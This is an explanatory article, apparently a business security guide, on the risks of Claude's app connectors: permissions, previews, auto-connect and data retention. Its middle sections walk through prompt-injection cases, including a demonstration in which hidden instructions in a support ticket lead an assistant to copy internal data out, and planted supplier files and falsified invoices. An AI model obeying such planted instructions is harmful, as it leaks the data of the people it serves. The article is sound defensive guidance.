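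Asana offered customers logs of their users' activity and told them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. It also reset every connection, so customers who wanted to reconnect had to do so by hand. SANS advised administrators to check AI-generated summaries as well, which was sensible because a summary might have included another company's deadline without naming the company.

The flaw shows that the limit "never beyond the user's own rights" is only as reliable as the service that enforces it. It is weak evidence about the security of V2, the server Claude uses now.

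### Instructions hidden in messages and files

An outsider can also try to misuse a connection that is working correctly by writing instructions for the assistant in a file it will read. This is called prompt injection. Claude receives the file's contents as text, just as it receives the user's request. If the file includes an instruction to send the firm's price list to a certain address, a person would find it odd and ignore it, but a language model may treat it as part of its job.

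The software developer Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration by security researchers, aimed at the MCP server of the software company Atlassian:

1. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains hidden instructions.
2. An employee asks a connected AI assistant to deal with the ticket.
3. The assistant follows the instructions, using the employee's permissions.
4. It copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or changes the company's records.

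The outsider doesn't need a password, because the employee's assistant does the work. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta", in which an assistant can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out.

The example firm could easily combine all three. Customers write the complaints in its Salesforce cases, suppliers write some of the files in its Box account, and strangers write the profiles that Clay finds. Its Slack contains private conversations, and an email connector could send them to anyone. Each connection may seem reasonable by itself, but Slack advises people to think carefully before using other MCP servers alongside its own.

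Users may also have more services active than they realise, since Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation without the user naming it. If the manager wants a summary of a stranger's PDF, it would be safer to first use the menu beside the message box to switch off Slack and email for that conversation.

Developers test models by planting instructions in documents and counting how often the model obeys. Even a low rate can be a risk, because an attacker can try more than once. In a hypothetical case where a model obeyed one planted instruction in 1,000, an attacker who planted instructions in 100 tickets would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent. An attacker who learned from the failures might do better.

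### What a preview can stop

A preview is a good defence against an action that looks wrong. Suppose a supplier's file contains instructions for Claude to post the customer list in a channel shared with other companies, and Claude drafts the message. The manager will see a list they didn't ask for and a channel they didn't choose, and can close the draft before anyone outside the firm sees it.

The preview is much weaker protection against a false fact in an otherwise normal message. Suppose someone has changed the bank account number on an invoice in Box, and a manager asks Claude to send the payment details to the firm's bookkeeper on Slack. The preview shows the right recipient and a polite message, but the wrong account number. Opening the invoice beside the chat doesn't help, because the false number is there too. The manager would have to call the supplier, using a phone number that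 didn't come from the invoice.

A preview also comes too late to control what Claude reads. By the time a draft appears, Claude may already have opened private messages and may have sent some of their contents to another service in a search or question. If Claude asks Hex why "Northside's secret discount" reduced May's revenue, it discloses the discount to Hex even though it is only requesting information.

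Some actions, such as creating a Figma draft or adding Asana tasks directly, have no preview, so the only check in the chat is the approval request before the tool call.

### What changed in November

The upgrade of 10 November 2026 gave some companies reason to review permissions they thought they had settled. Cornelißen warned administrators that if they had allowed all of a connector's tools, their organisations would receive the new functions automatically as Anthropic released them. Nobody would have to approve the move from charts or drafts in the chat to an app in which Claude makes changes directly.

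Anthropic says that interactive connectors use the same permissions the user granted when connecting the service, so an employee who could not edit a project in October still can't edit it through Claude. But an administrator who allowed every tool in the spring approved the tools that existed then, and may have expected Claude to do much less with them.

A connector's tools can also change without a big announcement. Anthropic tells developers that they can add, change or remove tools on their servers without resubmitting the connector, and that it schedules no re-reviews. Claude finds the new tools the next time it connects. Owners should therefore recheck the list of tools from time to time, especially for a service like Asana, whose authorisation already covers future tools.

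Cornelißen also recommends checking "auto-connect", which lets an administrator connect an app once for the whole organisation. Employees then get access the first time they log in, without choosing to connect their own accounts. In one version, still in beta, all roles get access by default. This is convenient for an app that everyone uses, but some people may have a working connection they don't know about.

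Claude could already create Asana projects and send Slack messages in January, so Cornelißen exaggerates slightly in calling its ability to write in these services new. Still, companies should be as strict with a connector's write access as they would be with a new colleague on probation, as Cornelißen advises.

### What the app learns and who keeps the data

Cornelißen found that none of Anthropic's pages on the upgrade explained what information about the conversation an embedded app receives or how long anyone stores the data it displays. The help centre referred readers to Anthropic's general privacy policy on storage and training.

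When Claude calls a connector's tool, the app's maker receives whatever Claude puts in the call. If a user asks for a presentation, for example, Claude might tell Canva that the firm doesn't want the client to see its prices. The app's isolated frame doesn't prevent this, because Claude sends the information deliberately. It is less clear what else an embedded app receives while it is open beside a long conversation on several subjects.

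Once the information reaches the outside service, that service's terms apply. Anthropic says connected services process data on their own systems, possibly outside the United States. Enterprise customers can require Claude's models to run only in the US, but this setting doesn't control where Asana or Canva handles their data. A company with rules about where its data may go has to check each service separately.

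If Claude quotes a restricted Box contract, the manager could also expose that passage by sharing the conversation with a colleague who can't open the contract. Organisations can prevent this by turning off sharing for chats that use connectors. Disconnecting Box would stop Claude from fetching the contract again, but presumably wouldn't remove the passage already quoted.
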